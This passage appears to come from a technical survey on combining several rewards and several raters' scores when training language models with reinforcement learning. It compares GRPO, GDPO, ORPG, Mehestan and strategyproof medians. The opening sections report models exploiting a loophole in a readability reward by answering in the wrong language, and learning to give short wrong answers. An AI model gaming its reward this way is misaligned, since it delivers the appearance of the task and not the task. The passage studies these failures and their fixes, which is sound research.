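Llama had the same problem when translating into Chinese. The share of its outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% with GRPO, but fell to 5.6% with separate standardisation. The researchers then added a large penalty for outputs in the wrong language. This cut the share to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with separate standardisation, and the gap in win rates between the two methods shrank from 38.5 percentage points to 2.5. Closing this loophole in the readability score worked almost as well as changing the scales, so most of the damage came from the loophole, which the unequal scales had made worth exploiting.

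In a third experiment, the models followed general instructions. One reward came from a reward model that tends to score long answers higher, and the other was higher for answers close to a reference length. For Llama, GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.37. Separate standardisation gave 5.28 and 0.42, almost the same as the untrained model's scores. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best outcome when two important rewards conflict. But a developer willing to give up 0.05 points on length for 0.30 points from the reward model would prefer GRPO's result, and the experiment doesn't show whether that is a good trade.

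### Adding first or standardising first

*GDPO* also standardises each reward separately, but mainly because it argues that GRPO discards information even when the rewards have the same scale. Suppose two responses to a prompt can each earn 0 or 1 on two rewards. If their totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the second response has earned both rewards instead of one. Standardising each reward separately and then summing gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second. GDPO then standardises the sums across the whole training batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

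The argument doesn't cover every case in which GRPO loses information. *GDPO* also gives the example of three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives no training signal, and the paper claims that GDPO would give one. Each reward has nonzero advantages by itself, but the two sets are exact opposites, so with equal weights they still add up to zero.

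The experiments cover three tasks. In the first, models learned to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. In the second, they solved competition mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. In the third, they wrote code, with rewards for passing tests and keeping within the limit, and in some runs for code that ran without errors. These are some of the results:

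| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5 1.5B | accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 7B | accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | over the length limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1 7B, two rewards | tests passed | 63.2% | 65.8% |
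| | over the length limit | 14.2% | 14.3% |

The tool-calling figures are averages of five runs. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted outputs. The format reward's range was a sixth of the correctness reward's, which may have contributed to the formatting failure, but GRPO with the division learned the format well with the same ranges.

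The mathematics experiments compared GDPO with GRPO on three models and five benchmarks, giving 15 comparisons. GDPO was more accurate in ten, GRPO was more accurate in four, and they tied in one. GDPO exceeded the length limit less often in all 15. On AIME, both methods left every model less accurate than before training, when most answers exceeded the limit. GDPO lost less accuracy there than GRPO, but it still gave up some accuracy for shorter answers.

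*Two is better than one* provides a cleaner test because it changes only the order in which rewards are standardised and added. Its two rewards, for agreement among the model's own answers and for certainty, need no answer key. When the researchers standardised each reward first, a 1.5-billion-parameter model peaked at 73.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and still scored 67.2% at step 280. When they added the rewards first, it peaked at 69.4% and scored 46.5% at step 280. The advantages had a standard deviation of about 1 in both versions, which rules out larger updates as the explanation for the difference.

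They also measured how strongly each reward pushed on the probabilities of the model's words. The certainty reward's push was 10 to 20 times as strong as the agreement reward's when the rewards were added before being standardised, but about as strong when each was standardised separately. This supports the explanation that differences in scale caused the decline, at least for this model and this pair of rewards.

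Separate standardisation was not enough to keep training stable, however. Without an extra penalty on the words that contributed most to the model's growing certainty, accuracy on GSM8K fell from a peak of 73.2% to 1.1% by step 340. With the penalty, it was 64.9%.

### When changing a weight does little

*GDPO* reports that weights often don't set priorities reliably when one reward is easier to earn than another, even if separate standardisation has made their scales equal. In the mathematics experiments, the models earned nearly the full reward for length within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first.

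The researchers then kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length for the 7-billion-parameter model. At length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME answers over the limit changed by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. It clearly rose only at 0.25. Halving the length weight halves the reward for a short answer relative to a correct one, but it doesn't make correct answers easier to find.

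With GRPO, a weight can have no effect. If every response to a prompt is wrong, only the length reward varies. Multiplying that reward by 0.25 also multiplies the standard deviation of the totals by 0.25, so the advantages stay the same. The model therefore learns to write short wrong answers just as quickly at either weight, unless the developer leaves such prompts out of training.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. This condition puts correctness ahead of length, since a wrong answer gets no reward for being short. With it, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, and 12.3% of its answers exceeded the length limit. GRPO reached 53.3%, with 29.2% of answers over the limit. Lowering the weight on the conditional reward from 1 to 0.25 then steadily increased the share of long answers, as a developer would expect.

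### Weights that change from prompt to prompt

Separate standardisation has a drawback that the average results may not show. If reward i has weight wᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ among the responses to a prompt, one point of that reward adds wᵢ/σᵢ to the advantage. Because wᵢ is fixed but σᵢ varies between prompts, the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness also varies, which nobody intended.

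Suppose a user asks how to bake bread, and the model writes four responses that are all harmless. With equal weights, the two methods rank them differently:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Raw total | Total after separate standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8.99 | 16.99 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 7 | 9.01 | 16.01 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 6 | 9.01 | 15.01 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 5 | 8.99 | 13.99 | −2.03 |

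The third response beats the first, although it is two points less helpful and only 0.02 points less harmful. On this prompt, 0.01 points of harmlessness counts for slightly more than one point of helpfulness. As with standardising across raters, a difference that is probably noise has as much influence as a large one.

Suppose another user asks for something dangerous, and the four responses score 1, 9, 9 and 1 for harmlessness. The standard deviation is 400 times as large as on the bread prompt, so each point of harmlessness counts for 1/400 as much. Here too, most developers would probably want the reverse. GRPO also divides by a number that differs between prompts, but it divides the total reward, so the criteria keep the relative weights the developer set within each prompt.

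Rewards of 0 or 1 have the same problem. Suppose that 8 of 16 answers to a mathematics problem are correct and 15 are within the length limit. After separate standardisation, a correct answer scores 1.9 points more than an incorrect one, while an answer within the limit scores 4 points more than one over it. A wrong answer within the limit therefore ranks above a correct one over it, although their raw totals are equal. The penalty for exceeding the limit grows as violations become rarer, which may help to explain why GDPO's models exceeded it less often than GRPO's on every mathematics benchmark. This larger penalty is useful only if the developer wants the limit enforced that strictly.

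Very small groups lose even more information. With two responses, standardising each reward separately turns any difference in scores into −0.71 and 0.71, so only the order remains. If one response is far safer and the other slightly more helpful, the advantages cancel under equal weights and the model learns nothing from the pair.

### Runs in which separate standardisation failed

Negative results are less common in print, but Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes four. He was training an agent that answers questions by searching over several turns. Its reward had five parts: the accuracy of the answer, how well the retrieved evidence supported it, cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. His best earlier run combined them into one reward in which good search behaviour counted only to the extent that the answer was correct. He then tried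 standardising the parts separately, in four versions:

| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| Five separate parts | failed |
| Parts based on search strategy | unstable, then crashed |
| Strategy parts that depended on correctness | no learning; ran out of memory at about step 213 |
| Parts based on the added value of each action within a budget | no learning by about step 250 |

None of the four beat the earlier run. Verma blames correlations between the parts, since a search that finds good evidence also tends to cost more. Negative correlations could cause this, but positive ones would not, because they make each reward correlate more strongly with the advantage. Suppose accuracy has a correlation of 0.2 with evidence and −0.4 with each of the other three parts. With equal weights after standardisation, its correlation with the advantage is zero, so training would not favour more accurate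 answers.

These runs are weak evidence against GDPO itself. Verma used his own variant, which he distinguishes from the published method, and he gives no final scores for the first two versions. The third run ended partly for lack of memory. The earlier run already made good behaviour depend on correctness, the change that helped most in the mathematics experiments. Still, the failures suggest that standardising rewards separately is a poor substitute for stating which reward has priority.

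### Fixed and shared scales

A developer can correct for unequal scales without letting the exchange rate vary between prompts. Ichihara and colleagues tried this by estimating each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on the 2021 translation data, and using those figures throughout training. The model didn't exploit the readability score, and it did only slightly worse than with separate standardisation in each group. They conclude that the rewards need a reasonable scale but don't have to be standardised within each group. But the figures depend on the data. Other years' translation data had different statistics, which they say made learning unstable.

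Fang and colleagues use a related approach in ORPG. They subtract each reward's group mean, so the advantages still compare responses to the same prompt, but they put both rewards on a shared scale. In the bread example, a difference of 0.02 in harmlessness would then stay small compared with a difference of two points in helpfulness.

Their experiment is also the only one of these to compare GRPO and GDPO directly on helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 100 steps with each method, repeated the training three times, and averaged the scores over three sets of test prompts. The last two rows keep a separate training objective for each reward. One simply adds the two resulting gradients, the directions in which each objective would change the model, and the other is the full ORPG method:

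| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| Shared scale, gradients added | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |

GDPO's lead over GRPO is small. On harmlessness it is 0.024 points, less than the standard deviation between runs of either method. Standardising these two criteria separately therefore made little difference. ORPG leads on both criteria, so it ranks first under any choice of units or positive weights.

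The shared scale explains at most part of that lead. The version that adds the gradients scores 0.26 points higher than GDPO on harmlessness and only slightly higher on helpfulness, and it also differs from GDPO in having separate objectives. Most of the gain in helpfulness comes from the way ORPG combines the gradients. When they point in broadly the same direction, ORPG moves partway towards a sum in which their sizes are less unequal. If one gradient is four times as large as the other, it counts as only twice as large in this sum. ORPG therefore does adjust the balance between the rewards, but it bases the adjustment on a whole batch of prompts instead of on the responses to one prompt.

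In the mathematics experiment by Fang and colleagues, GDPO did not prevent a loss of accuracy. GRPO, GDPO and a third method all averaged between 59.3% and 60.7%, roughly five or six points below the untrained model. ORPG averaged 66.7%, about one point above the untrained model, with responses 19% shorter. ORPG compared lengths only among correct answers and gave correctness priority when the gradients conflicted, so this result again supports setting an explicit priority.

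How much these methods help may depend on the model. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* trained models for accuracy, conciseness and clarity with nine existing ways of combining rewards (not including GDPO) and one of its own. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the nine existing methods improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B, with the same training procedure, seven of the nine improved all three, and only the plain weighted sum sacrificed one reward for the others.

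## What if each rater uses a private scale?

If all raters share a scale, a developer can correct it with a single conversion. Equivariance applies only in that case. When raters each use their own scale, none of the three medians, not even the Tukey median, gives any protection.

Suppose rater 3 in the three-rater example marks harmlessness three points lower on every response. She still prefers the same responses by the same margins, but her vector for response A changes from (9, 6) to (9, 3), and her vector for the rival changes from (6, 4) to (6, 1). The coordinatewise median for A falls from (5, 6) to (5, 3), while the rival's stays at (6, 4). The table gives response A's reward first.

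| Rule | Original scores | Rater 3 three points lower |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinatewise median | 11 to 10 | 8 to 10 |
| Tukey median | 10.33 to 10 | 9.33 to 10 |
| Geometric median | 9.92 to 10 | 7.71 to 10 |
| Mean | 10.33 to 10 | 9.33 to 9 |

The coordinatewise verdict flips because rater 3 gives the middle harmlessness score for A, so the median falls when her score does. Her score for the rival becomes the lowest of the three, and the other two scores keep the median at 4. An offset of just over one point is enough to flip the verdict. A difference in slope can also flip it. If she halved all her harmlessness scores, the medians would again be (5, 3) and (6, 4).

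The mean does better here than any median. Rater 3's offset lowers both means by one point, so A's lead stays the same. This works only if the same raters score both responses, and it doesn't correct for differences in slope between raters' scales.

Combining each rater's scores into a weighted total before taking the median doesn't help in general either. When rater 3 marks lower, A still loses by a median total of 9 to 10, but if rater 2 marked harmlessness four points higher, A would win by 11 to 10.

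A developer could instead take the median of the raters' differences between the two responses, which cancels every offset. Response A's median lead is then −1 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness, so it wins by 1 point overall. But with three responses, this method can produce a cycle. If three raters score them (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2), the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each by a median of 1.

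### Separately fitted reward models

A developer who fits a separate reward model to each rater's comparisons has the same problem, because comparisons don't set a common zero or unit for the models. Even if all the raters agreed completely, model i would output aᵢ × quality + bᵢ, with its own slope aᵢ and offset bᵢ.

Reward models have an advantage over human raters because every model can score every response. When no scores are missing, a natural solution is to normalise each voter's scores and then combine them, according to *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024). For reward models, that means standardising each model's scores over the same large set of responses, with a separate shift for each prompt. Human raters usually score only a small part of the material, so normalising each rater's scores separately can fail.

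### Why each rater can't be normalised alone

Suppose four responses have true harmlessness values of 2, 4, 6 and 10, and two equally large groups of raters agree on these values but report them on different scales. Group X scores only the first three responses, halving the true value and adding 2. Group Y scores only the last three, subtracting 3 from the true value.

| Response | True value | Group X | Group Y | Median of raw scores | Median after 0-to-1 rescaling | Mehestan |
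|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 3 | 0 | −0.21 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 10 | – | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1.46 |

The raw medians rank response 1 above response 2, although everyone who scored both scored response 1 lower. Rescaling each rater's scores to a range of 0 to 1 restores the order but distorts the gaps. If group X were the larger group, responses 3 and 4 would tie at 1, because response 3 is the best response group X saw. The gaps in the last column are in the true ratio of 1 to 1 to 2.

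Allouah and colleagues prove that this failure is general. Under mild conditions, no rule that normalises each voter's scores separately and then combines them item by item can always recover preferences that all the voters share. In their proof, items are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each voter scores the first two items and one other. After 0-to-1 rescaling, every item from the third onwards scores 1, whether it is worth 3 or 300. As the number of items grows, the correlation between the result and the true values goes to zero.

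### How Mehestan finds a common scale

Their algorithm, Mehestan, uses the items that voters have in common to work out how their scales relate. For the example, with plenty of raters in both groups, it goes like this:

1. Rescale each rater's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Group X now has 0, 0.5 and 1, and group Y has 0, 0.33 and 1.
2. Estimate relative scales. For raters n and m, take every pair of responses that both scored and that each scored differently, divide m's gap by n's gap, and average these ratios. Both groups scored responses 2 and 3, with gaps of 0.5 and 0.33. Group Y's scores therefore suggest multiplying X's by 0.67, and X's suggest multiplying Y's by 1.5. Raters in the same group suggest a factor of 1.
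3. Average the suggestions robustly. The factors are 0.83 for X and 1.25 for Y, so the scores become 0, 0.42 and 0.83 for X, and 0, 0.42 and 1.25 for Y.
4. Find the shifts in the same way, from average differences on shared responses. Group X moves down by 0.21 and group Y moves up by 0.21. Both now give response 2 a score of 0.21 and response 3 a score of 0.63.
5. For each response, take a regularised median of the adjusted scores.

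The regularised median of scores x₁, …, xₙ is the point z that minimises

z²/(2ℓ) + |x₁ − z| + … + |xₙ − z|

Without the first term, this is the ordinary median. The first term pulls the result towards zero, and each rater can pull against it with only one unit of force, so n raters can't move a response further than nℓ from zero. Mehestan sets ℓ to L/7, where L is a limit that the developer chooses. At L = 0.1, a response that only 20 raters scored can't get a result above 0.29, and response 4 needs at least 103 raters to reach its result of 1.46.

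The robust average in steps 3 and 4 starts from a regularised median too. It moves any suggestion outside an allowed interval around this median to the nearest edge of the interval, then takes the mean. The interval widens as more raters take part, so with enough raters it contains every suggestion and the result is the plain mean.

This caution is necessary because sharing information about scales gives dishonest raters a new way to manipulate the result. A rater could try to shrink the scale of someone she disagrees with until that person's preferences hardly count.

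### What the guarantee requires

The first of two main results that Allouah and colleagues prove is that removing any one rater changes the score of any response by at most L. Of this limit, L/7 covers a rater's effect on other people's scales, 5L/7 covers the effect on shifts, and L/7 covers the effect on the final median. An ordinary median has no such limit. If 50 raters give a response 2 and 50 give it 9, the next rater can set the median to either value. And when only dishonest raters have scored a response, they control its median.

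The second result is that Mehestan recovers the shared preferences, up to one overall scale and shift, under three conditions:

- All voters agree, apart from their private scales and shifts.
- Every two voters have at least one pair of items in common that each of them scored differently.
- More than N₀ voters score each item, where N₀ = (8/L) × (largest gap / smallest nonzero gap)², with both gaps taken from the true values.

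In the example, the largest gap is 8 and the smallest is 2, so at L = 0.1 the guarantee requires more than 1,280 raters per response. If the true values are whole points from 0 to 10, it could require more than 8,000. Fewer raters may be enough, but these numbers are far larger than any panel of reward models, and a stricter limit on each voter raises them further.

The experiments used far fewer scores. Allouah and colleagues simulated 150 voters and 300 items, gave each honest voter a random scale and shift, and measured how well the results correlated with the true scores over 20 runs. They also hid the best fifth of the items from half the voters and the worst fifth from the other half. The plain median failed to recover the true scores. Mehestan recovered them once voters scored enough items, but the median of 0-to-1 scores still did not. With very few scores, the median of 0-to-1 scores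 did better than Mehestan.

A likely reason is that two voters need two items in common to compare their scales, and when each voter has a 10% chance of scoring each available item, they share only about two on average.

In another test, honest voters scored about 8% of the items, while malicious voters all submitted the same random scores for every item. Mehestan did poorly with no limit on each voter's influence, and setting the limit L to 0.1 made it more tolerant of malicious voters. Without malicious voters, the limit reduced accuracy only slightly. But the honest voters in these simulations differed only in the scale and shift of their scores, so the tests show little about panels that disagree in other ways. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no rule with a limit like L can always recover the view of a mere majority.

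The three-rater example has only two responses, too few for any of this to work. Rescaling each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1 removes rater 3's offset, but it also removes the size of every rater's preference. Raters 1 and 3 now give A a 1 for harmlessness and the rival a 0, and rater 2 does the opposite. On helpfulness, raters 1 and 2 favour the rival and rater 3 favours A. With equal weights, the two responses then tie under Mehestan.

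### How Tournesol uses it

Tournesol is an open-source platform where people compare YouTube videos and say which one they would recommend more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) describes the scoring system that the platform has used since September 2023. At the time of the revision, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos, or about 19 comparisons per user.

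Tournesol fits a separate set of scores to each user's comparisons, using a generalised Bradley-Terry model, and then puts them on a common scale. This is close to what a developer with one reward model per rater would have to do, except that a user's scores cover only the videos she compared. Hoang and colleagues changed Mehestan in four ways:

- They skip the 0-to-1 rescaling, because comparisons already give scores of a reasonable size.
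- They first align up to 100 of the most active users who are sufficiently trusted, and then fit everyone else to them.
- They use a regularised median instead of an average to estimate the relative scale of two users. An average of ratios is fragile, since one pair of videos that a user scored almost equally can produce a huge ratio.
- They track how uncertain each estimate is, and give uncertain scores less pull.

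For a video's final score, Tournesol replaces the median with a regularised 20% quantile, which favours videos that nearly everyone rates well over videos that half the users love and the other half hate. At least three users must score a video before it can reach the recommendation threshold. *Pipeline*, the software documentation, lists the same design as the default, with Mehestan at L = 0.1 and a 20% quantile.

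The deployment shows that the method can run on real data, but there are no true scores to check its results against. After alignment the scores had very heavy tails, with many values more than 30 standard deviations from the mean, so Hoang and colleagues standardised them again using a range meant to fit 90% of the scores. They did not survey users systematically, though several active users welcomed the change.

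The software processes one criterion at a time, so it doesn't determine how much weight each criterion gets relative to the others. In the example with groups X and Y, one true point of harmlessness became 0.21 on Mehestan's scale. If every rater had scored all four responses, it would have become 0.125. The scale's unit depends on which raters scored which responses, and a developer who runs helpfulness and harmlessness through Mehestan separately has to set the weights afterwards.

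### Caring more or marking more boldly

All this assumes that multiplying a person's scores by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change what the scores mean. Allouah and colleagues take this assumption from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Under this assumption, a rater whose scores are widely spread has no stronger preferences than one whose scores are close together.

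Suppose one rater scores two responses 1 and 9 for harmlessness, and another scores them 6 and 5. The midpoints are 3.5 and 7, so the second response wins. If each rater's two scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the responses tie. The tie is right if the first rater just tends to give extreme scores, but wrong if she has seen a serious danger in the first response that the other rater thinks is minor.

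The raters' scores on other responses can provide some evidence of whether the first rater's unusually large gap reflects greater concern about harm or only wider use of the scale. If both raters use similar ranges elsewhere, Mehestan keeps much of that gap. But if her scores are widely spread across all responses, they don't show which explanation is right. If the scores come from a reward model fitted to her choices, the spread could also mean that she chooses more consistently. When the cause is unclear, giving both raters the same range is a decision to give them equal influence.

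The same question arises with shifts. A rater who believes every response is three points more dangerous than the others think gives the same scores as one who agrees with the others but marks three points low, and Mehestan moves both raters' scores up. This doesn't change how either rater ranks the responses, but it matters if the developer rejects every response below a minimum harmlessness score.

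The ambiguity also exists within one rater's scores. If her harmlessness scores run from 0 to 10 and her helpfulness scores from 4 to 6, she may mean that the responses differ much more in harm than in usefulness. Rescaling each criterion separately removes this difference in spread, while rescaling all her scores by the same factor preserves it. Using the same factor makes sense only if her two scales share a unit, and the scales of two separately fitted reward models do not.

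## What changes when the median is taken over reward-model parameters?

A developer who fits one reward model per rater can take a median of the models' parameters instead of their scores. This gives a single reward function that applies to every response. But the parameters depend on how the developer represents responses as numbers, so the same opinions can produce different medians under different representations.

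The simplest case is a linear reward. A fixed function φ turns each response x into a list of numbers called features, and rater i's reward is

rᵢ(x) = θᵢ·φ(x)

where θᵢ is a list of parameters, one per feature. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume rewards of this form and take the coordinatewise median of the raters' parameters.

### The same opinions in another feature basis

The developer can replace the features φ with mixtures of them, Mφ, for any invertible matrix M. Each rater's reward for each response stays the same if every rater's θ becomes (Mᵀ)⁻¹θ, which is the conversion that weights need when criteria are mixed. Refitting the models to the same comparisons without regularisation would produce these new parameters.

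Suppose the three raters have parameters (1, 8), (5, 2) and (9, 6). Response B has features (1, 0), so its reward is a rater's first parameter, and response C has features (0, 1), so its reward is the second. Rater 1 prefers C by 8 to 1, rater 2 prefers B by 5 to 2, and rater 3 prefers B by 9 to 6. The coordinatewise median of the parameters is (5, 6), which ranks C above B even though two of the three raters prefer B.

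We now replace the two features with half their sum and half their difference. Each rater's new parameters are the sum and difference of their old ones, so all three raters still assign the same rewards as before. The medians of the new parameters are 9 and 3, which correspond to the vector (6, 3) in the old basis. Response B's new features are (0.5, 0.5) and C's are (0.5, −0.5), so the median parameters give B a reward of 6 and C a reward of 3, reversing the earlier ranking.

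The table gives B's reward first. In the last column the developer halves the first feature, which doubles its parameter.

| Median of the parameters | Original features | Half-sum and half-difference | First feature halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinatewise | 5 to 6 | 6 to 3 | 5 to 6 |
| Geometric | 5.37 to 4.55 | 5.37 to 4.55 | 5.01 to 2.33 |
| Tukey | 5 to 5.33 | 5 to 5.33 | 5 to 5.33 |

The Tukey median gives the same reward function in every basis. The geometric median gives the same reward function when the developer rotates the features or multiplies them all by one number. The coordinatewise median does so when the developer rescales, reorders or reverses the sign of individual features. Halving the first feature doesn't change how the geometric median ranks B and C, but it can change other rankings. For example, a response with features (0, 1.2) scores 5.46 to B's 5.37 in the original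 units, but 2.80 to B's 5.01 after the halving.

The argument for treating helpfulness and harmlessness as privileged axes was that raters answered questions about them. This argument rarely applies to features, which in a neural reward model may be the outputs of the last hidden layer. Raters were not asked about those outputs.

A developer can avoid the problem by taking the median of the raters' rewards for each response, since those rewards don't depend on the basis, but the resulting reward function is no longer linear. For example, a response with features (1, 1) gets 9, the median of 9, 7 and 15, while B and C get 5 and 6.

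### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues chose the coordinatewise median to reduce raters' incentive to lie. In their model, each rater wants the trained policy (the rule for choosing responses) to earn a high reward by that rater's own standards, and may answer comparisons dishonestly to get it. They show that raters can gain by doing this under existing methods. Suppose two raters have parameters (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two possible responses have features (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0). If the raters' rewards are added, the balanced response scores 1 and the other scores 0.75. If the first rater pretends to have parameters (1, −1), the balanced response scores 0.5 and the other scores 0.75, so the other is chosen and the first rater's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

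Without further assumptions, preventing such lies can greatly reduce the average reward. Roughly, under the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, only a dictatorship is immune to strategic voting when there are three or more possible outcomes. A dictator might pick a response worth 1 to herself and almost nothing to the others, even when another response is worth nearly 1 to everyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that, with n raters, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/n of the best possible average reward.

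Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids this result by restricting the problem. An MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the parameters that make a rater's observed choices most probable. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit each rater's parameters to that rater's comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model.
2. Put a confidence region around each estimate, an ellipsoid that shrinks as the rater makes more comparisons.
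3. Collect all the coordinatewise medians that can result from taking one parameter vector from each region.
4. Rate every policy by its lowest average reward over these medians, and choose the policy with the highest rating.

The restriction is an assumption by Kleine Buening and colleagues that the average features policies can achieve fill a hyperrectangle, a box with sides parallel to the feature axes. If each feature runs from −1 to 1, a policy can then combine any level of one feature with any level of the others.

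Suppose the developer knows the reported parameters exactly. The best policy for the median sets each feature to 1 if its median parameter is positive and to −1 if it is negative. A rater who likes a feature therefore has nothing to gain if its median is already positive. If the median is negative, her honest report is already above it, so raising her report changes nothing and lowering it can only lower the median. Because the features can be set independently, the same argument applies to each of them, and no rater can do better than by reporting honestly.

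With an odd number of raters, this amounts to a majority vote on each feature. Raters' private scales also have no effect in this ideal case, because multiplying one rater's parameters by a positive number doesn't change their signs.

The box also determines the basis, up to rescaling, reordering and reversing the signs of features. These are the only linear changes that turn one such box into another, and the coordinatewise median is equivariant under all of them. Where the assumption holds, there is therefore no need to choose between two bases.

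But this is a strong assumption. If the features were helpfulness and harmlessness, it would require some policy to be as helpful as possible and as harmless as possible at the same time, with no trade-off between them. When there is a trade-off, a rater can gain by lying. Suppose B and C are the only responses available. If everyone reports honestly, the median is (5, 6) and the policy selects C, which is worth 2 to rater 2. If rater 2 reports (7, 2) instead of (5, 2), the median becomes (7, 6) and the policy selects B, which is worth 5 to rater 2.

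The achievable averages in this example form a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), diagonal to the original axes. In the other basis, half the sum is always 0.5 and half the difference runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so the segment is a box with one side of length zero. The median of the differences is then a majority vote between B and C, and B wins without anyone lying. So the right basis depends on which responses are available. With three responses whose features form a triangle, no basis turns the achievable set into a box.

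### What its guarantees require

Real comparisons are noisy, so an honest rater's estimated parameter can have the wrong sign, and a lie might correct for that. The algorithm is therefore only approximately strategyproof. If each of n raters makes m comparisons and there are d features, a rater's gain from lying is at most, with probability 1 − δ,

constant × κᵢ × √((d + ln(n/δ))/m)

κᵢ measures how poorly the pairs shown to rater i cover the features of every possible policy. It is large if some feature hardly varies within those pairs. Raters can't manipulate it, since it depends on the pairs and not on the raters' answers. Quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves the bound.

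A second guarantee limits how far the policy falls short of the highest average reward. With n raters and m comparisons per rater, the bound is of order √(d/n) + n√(d/m), ignoring logarithms and coverage. The second term has a factor of n because the algorithm takes medians over whole confidence regions. If m is fixed, adding raters eventually makes the bound worse. As n grows, the bound approaches zero only if m grows faster than n².

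The proof of the √(d/n) part treats raters' parameters as independent draws from one distribution and claims that their median approaches their mean as the panel grows. This is true if the distribution is symmetric, but not in general. Suppose 60% of raters have a parameter of −1 for some feature and 40% have 4. The mean is 1, so the average reward is highest with the feature at 1, but the median is −1 and the algorithm sets the feature to −1. Adding raters doesn't close this gap. The median, like a majority vote, doesn't reflect how strongly the minority cares, so the guarantee of a nearly optimal average holds only when that doesn't matter.

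### Strategyproof rules need axes

Classical theorems on strategyproof medians assume that a participant wants the combined vector to be close to her own. Moulin showed in 1980 that, on a single criterion, the relevant strategyproof rules are medians of the real reports and some fixed, invented reports called phantoms. For example, if three raters' parameters for a feature are −1, 2 and 5, and there are two phantoms at 0, the median is 0. A developer could use these phantoms as a safeguard, because they give a feature no weight unless all three raters agree on its sign. Phantoms at 0 stay at 0 when the features are rescaled, but the developer would have to convert any others to the new units.

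Kim and Roush (1984) extended this to the plane in *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions*. They proved that every continuous, strategyproof rule that treats participants alike is a median of this kind, taken coordinate by coordinate, "in some coordinate system". For an odd panel of n, Goel and Hann-Caruthers set out how further conditions narrow the choice:

| Condition, besides treating participants alike and strategyproofness | Phantoms |
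|---|---|
| continuity | n + 1 |
| following a unanimous panel | n − 1 |
| Pareto optimality | none |

None of these conditions selects the axes. With Euclidean distance, rotating them first gives an equally strategyproof rule.

If raters weigh the criteria unequally, coordinatewise medians along some axes are no longer strategyproof. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2020), in *Monotonic Norms and Orthogonal Issues in Multidimensional Voting*, prove that coordinatewise medians are strategyproof exactly when the raters' distance measure is "orthant-monotonic" in the chosen coordinates. Roughly, this means that moving one coordinate towards a rater's ideal, with the others fixed, never takes the result farther from that ideal.

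In the three-rater example, medians of sums and differences give (6, 3) when everyone reports honestly. Suppose rater 1, whose vector is (1, 8), counts each point of harmlessness double, so that her distance is √(a² + 4b²). Her distance from the honest result is 11.2. If she reports (5, 10) instead, the medians become 15 and 3, the result is (9, 6), and her distance falls to 8.9. With plain Euclidean distance, the same lie would have increased her distance. With medians of helpfulness and harmlessness, she can't gain by lying at either weighting, so those axes are safer when raters may care about one criterion more than the other.

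Coordinatewise medians can stop being strategyproof if a rater's ideal level of one criterion depends on the level of the other. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, show that strategyproof rules split into one rule per coordinate when preferences are separable, meaning that they have no such dependence. They also consider preferences of the form −(x − p)ᵀA(x − p), where p is the ideal point and the off-diagonal entries of A describe the dependence. If voters may have even small off-diagonal entries, dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that choose the voters' ideal point whenever they all share the same one.

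Strategyproofness also protects only against raters who misreport alone. In the original example, the coordinatewise median is (5, 6), which is 4 units from both rater 2 and rater 3. If both report (7, 4), the median moves there, and both distances fall to 2.83.

Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019) use the freedom to choose axes in *Voting on multiple issues*. They give the example of the US Congress, which in 1974 replaced votes on one appropriation at a time with an initial vote on total spending, and they represent this reform as a 45-degree rotation. For a large electorate whose ideal points on two issues are independent and follow the same log-concave distribution (such as the normal), majority votes on the sum and the difference achieve at least 88% of the best possible efficiency, measured by squared distances.

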